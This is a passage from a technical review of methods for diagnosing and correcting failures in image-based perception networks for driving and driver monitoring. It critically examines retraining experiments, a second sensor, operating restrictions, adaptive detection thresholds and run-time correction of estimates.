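| Head position (IEE-Humans) | 51.03% | 69.68% | 60.65% | 55.57% |

The choice of images mattered much more here than for SAFE. Retraining on random images made two of the three networks worse, while retraining on SEDE's images improved all three, by up to 18.65 percentage points. Fahmy and colleagues suggest that random images from the less realistic simulator rarely showed the conditions that cause failures, so easy cases dominated the retraining.

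The evaluation again uses the test set that supplied the clusters. For head position, all 500 photographs show the same person, and the gain of 18.65 points corresponds to about 93 photographs. SEDE had searched for simulated images that the network processed similarly to that person's failing photographs. The retraining may therefore have adapted the network to that one face.

In each repetition, the researchers also retrained the network three times and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the test set. If accuracy varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of two points, the best of three will score about 1.7 points too high on average. They did the same for HUDD and random images, so this selection affects the gain over the original network more than the comparison between methods.

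### Failure rates for each cause

A better check compares the network's failure rates on new images before and after retraining, separately for each suspected cause. It also needs a second copy of the network, retrained on the same number of random images, for comparison. The figures below are made up.

| New test images | Before | After images of hidden eyes | After random images |
|---|---|---|---|
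| Hidden eye | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| Head near a class border | 40% | 32% | 30% |
| Neither | 10% | 8% | 8% |

Random images reduce the failure rate for hidden eyes by 15 points, and targeted images reduce it by 25 points more than that. With 200 test images per row, the margin of error for this 25-point difference is about ±9 points. The targeted images have no advantage in the other two rows, as the diagnosis predicts. If all three rows had improved equally under both treatments, the engineers would have learned only that the network needed more data. They should repeat both retrainings several times to average out random variation.

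Retraining cannot show which of two properties causes the errors if the retraining pictures show both. Pictures of hidden eyes also show turned heads, so an improvement after retraining on them would support either diagnosis. Turned heads and shadows can occur separately, so engineers can retrain one copy of the network on turned heads without shadows and another on forward-facing heads in shadow, then test both on new pictures that show both properties. If the turned head is the cause, the first copy should improve more.

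A correct description of the failing images can also fail the check if the remedy is wrong. For example, the gaze-direction network was missing a class, and more training images would not have added it.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* comes close to checking each cause individually. It adds 85% of the failing images in one cluster to the training set, retrains the network, and tests it on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. It does this five times for each of the ten largest clusters, leaving out the smaller ones because they have too few images.

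*GIST* (2023) reports a similar experiment. After the image classifier DenseNet was retrained on one cluster of failures, its accuracy was 74–100% on that cluster and 7–10% on the others. For VGG-19, another image classifier, the figures were 45–71% and 8–12%. The images came from an automatic test generator. The separation was weaker for text classifiers, where retraining on one cluster sometimes corrected about half of the failures in the others.

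*GIST* concludes that each cluster represents a single type of fault. The low accuracy on the other clusters serves as a control, since it shows how much retraining helps in general. But images in a cluster look alike, so a network that learns to classify most of them correctly will probably get the rest right too, whatever caused the errors. The experiment also cannot detect when one cause is split over two clusters, because training on images with the left eye hidden might do little for images with the right eye hidden.

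Another problem is that retraining on a cluster with only one kind of mistake, such as cats classified as dogs, may simply make the network answer "cat" more often. The remaining failures would disappear, but the network would misclassify some dogs that it previously recognised. Engineers should therefore also test similar images that the original network got right. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* makes such clusters more likely by including the correct and predicted classes in the data it clusters.

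Reweighting existing training images, instead of adding new ones, rules out extra data as the explanation for any improvement. Zhang and colleagues did this for bicycles partly hidden by a person. They used GH-ESD to find such bicycles in the COCO training set and adapted GroupDRO, a training method that gives more weight to groups the network handles badly. The detector's precision and recall improved for bicycles as a class. This would support the diagnosis only if the improvement were larger for partly hidden bicycles than for the others.

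*SafeFix* (2025) addresses one development defect, too few training images of a condition. It looks for slices on which the network has low accuracy and which make up less than a preset share of the training data, such as images of smiling people with red hair for a network that detects lipstick. It then generates images of that condition, uses a vision-language model to discard unsuitable ones, and retrains the network. Engineers need access to the training set to establish that a condition is rare in it.

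### A second sensor or a narrower range of use

A company that cannot retrain its supplier's network can change the system around it. Attaoui and colleagues mention adding a different type of sensor. For example, a car could switch from its camera to lidar, a laser scanner, when visibility is poor.

The benefit depends on whether both sensors fail together:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(second sensor misses, given that the camera misses).

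Suppose the camera network misses 30% of pedestrians in low sun. If a second sensor misses 5% of those, the pair misses 1.5%. If it misses 20% of them because many are also partly hidden, the pair misses 6%. Engineers therefore need to know enough about the cause to choose a sensor that the same condition does not affect. They also have to let the second sensor report pedestrians on its own, because a sensor that only confirms the camera network's detections would not prevent any misses. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a second sensor can verify a detection, while a missed pedestrian goes unnoticed.

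Engineers can also restrict the conditions in which the system may operate, as Salvi and colleagues did, but the benefit depends on how well a monitor detects those conditions. If low sun occurs in 2% of driving and the monitor detects 90% of it, the restriction prevents 90% of the failures in low sun. But if the monitor also wrongly reports low sun in 3% of other driving, the system will be unavailable for 4.7% of driving, more than twice as often as low sun occurs.

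A restriction can reduce failures even when the diagnosis is wrong. In the example of turned heads and shadows, the shadow had no effect, yet excluding every picture with a shadow would remove 91 of the 140 failures. This would work only while shadows and turned heads occurred together, and a driver who turned their head under an overcast sky would still be at risk.

### Lowering the detection threshold for poor images

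Kees and colleagues' method makes a pedestrian detector more cautious when image quality is poor. Detectors discard detections whose confidence score is below a threshold, and the method lowers this threshold for images whose quality differs from that of the training images.

It calculates 12 properties of each image, including brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels. A normalizing flow, a network that learns how likely different combinations of values are, then compares them with the training images and gives the image a score *L*. The detection threshold is

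*c* = ½ tanh(0.15 × (*L* − 33)) + ½,

with an upper limit of 0.7. An image with *L* = 33 has a threshold of 0.5, and one with *L* = 23 has a threshold of about 0.05. The detector would discard a possible pedestrian with a confidence of 0.3 in the first image but report it in the second.

*L* fell as the researchers artificially added darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare or the distortion of a faulty camera shutter to images. They then applied the method to two detectors on the BDD100K driving images.

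| Detector | Recall, fixed threshold | Recall, variable threshold | Precision, fixed threshold | Precision, variable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 42.8% | 47.4% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| DETR | 60.5% | 62.7% | 36.6% | 34.9% |

These are averages per image. With YOLOv11, recall rose in 377 images and precision fell in 25. However, the fixed threshold was 0.7, the highest value the variable threshold can take, so the method can only add detections and could not have lowered recall. A fixed threshold of 0.5 might have done just as well. Showing that adjusting for image quality helps would require comparing the method with a lower fixed threshold that gives the same precision.

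Engineers can use this method without diagnosing individual failures or retraining the detector. They need the detector's confidence scores and the training images, and the failures must be related to the quality of the whole image. A sharp, well-lit picture of a partly hidden pedestrian would keep the high threshold. Kees and colleagues also acknowledge that with a completely corrupted image, the system would always report a pedestrian and the car would never drive.

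### Correcting the network's estimates while driving

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) leave the perception networks unchanged and correct the estimates that the controller receives. They tested this in CARLA on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, with one network detecting the vehicle and another the lane.

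The researchers collected 5,000 pairs of true and estimated values in 20 kinds of weather. They used these to train a third network that predicts, for any estimate *y*, a set *S*(*y*) of true situations that could have produced it. The controller acts on the most dangerous situation in the set that it can still handle safely. If the estimated distance in fog is 30 metres but the true distance could be anywhere between 22 and 35, the car behaves as if it were 22. The car remains safe as long as the true situation is always in the set and an action that is safe in a dangerous situation is also safe in a less dangerous one.

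The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. When true values replaced the networks' estimates, the car completed all 54 safely. With the networks' estimates, it left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead in 45 scenarios, which were all those with fog and rain. Perception errors were therefore necessary for these failures. The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures and lengthened the journeys by an average of 2.8% compared with perfect perception.

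Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to moments when the true situation was outside the predicted set. This happened in 8.8% of their test data, so it probably also happened during many of the 33 successful journeys. To support their explanation, they would have to show that it happened more often, or at worse moments, in the 12 failures. Success also depended on the controller. The correction succeeded in all 15 unsafe scenarios with one controller, in 12 of 15 with another and in only 6 of 15 with the third, although all three used the same perception networks.

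The method does not depend on why the networks misjudge a distance in fog, so its success would not confirm any particular explanation. But experts must name the main environmental factors in advance, because the 5,000 examples have to cover them. If nobody had identified low sun as a problem, the examples might not include it. The predicted set could then be too narrow in low sun, and the car would follow too closely.
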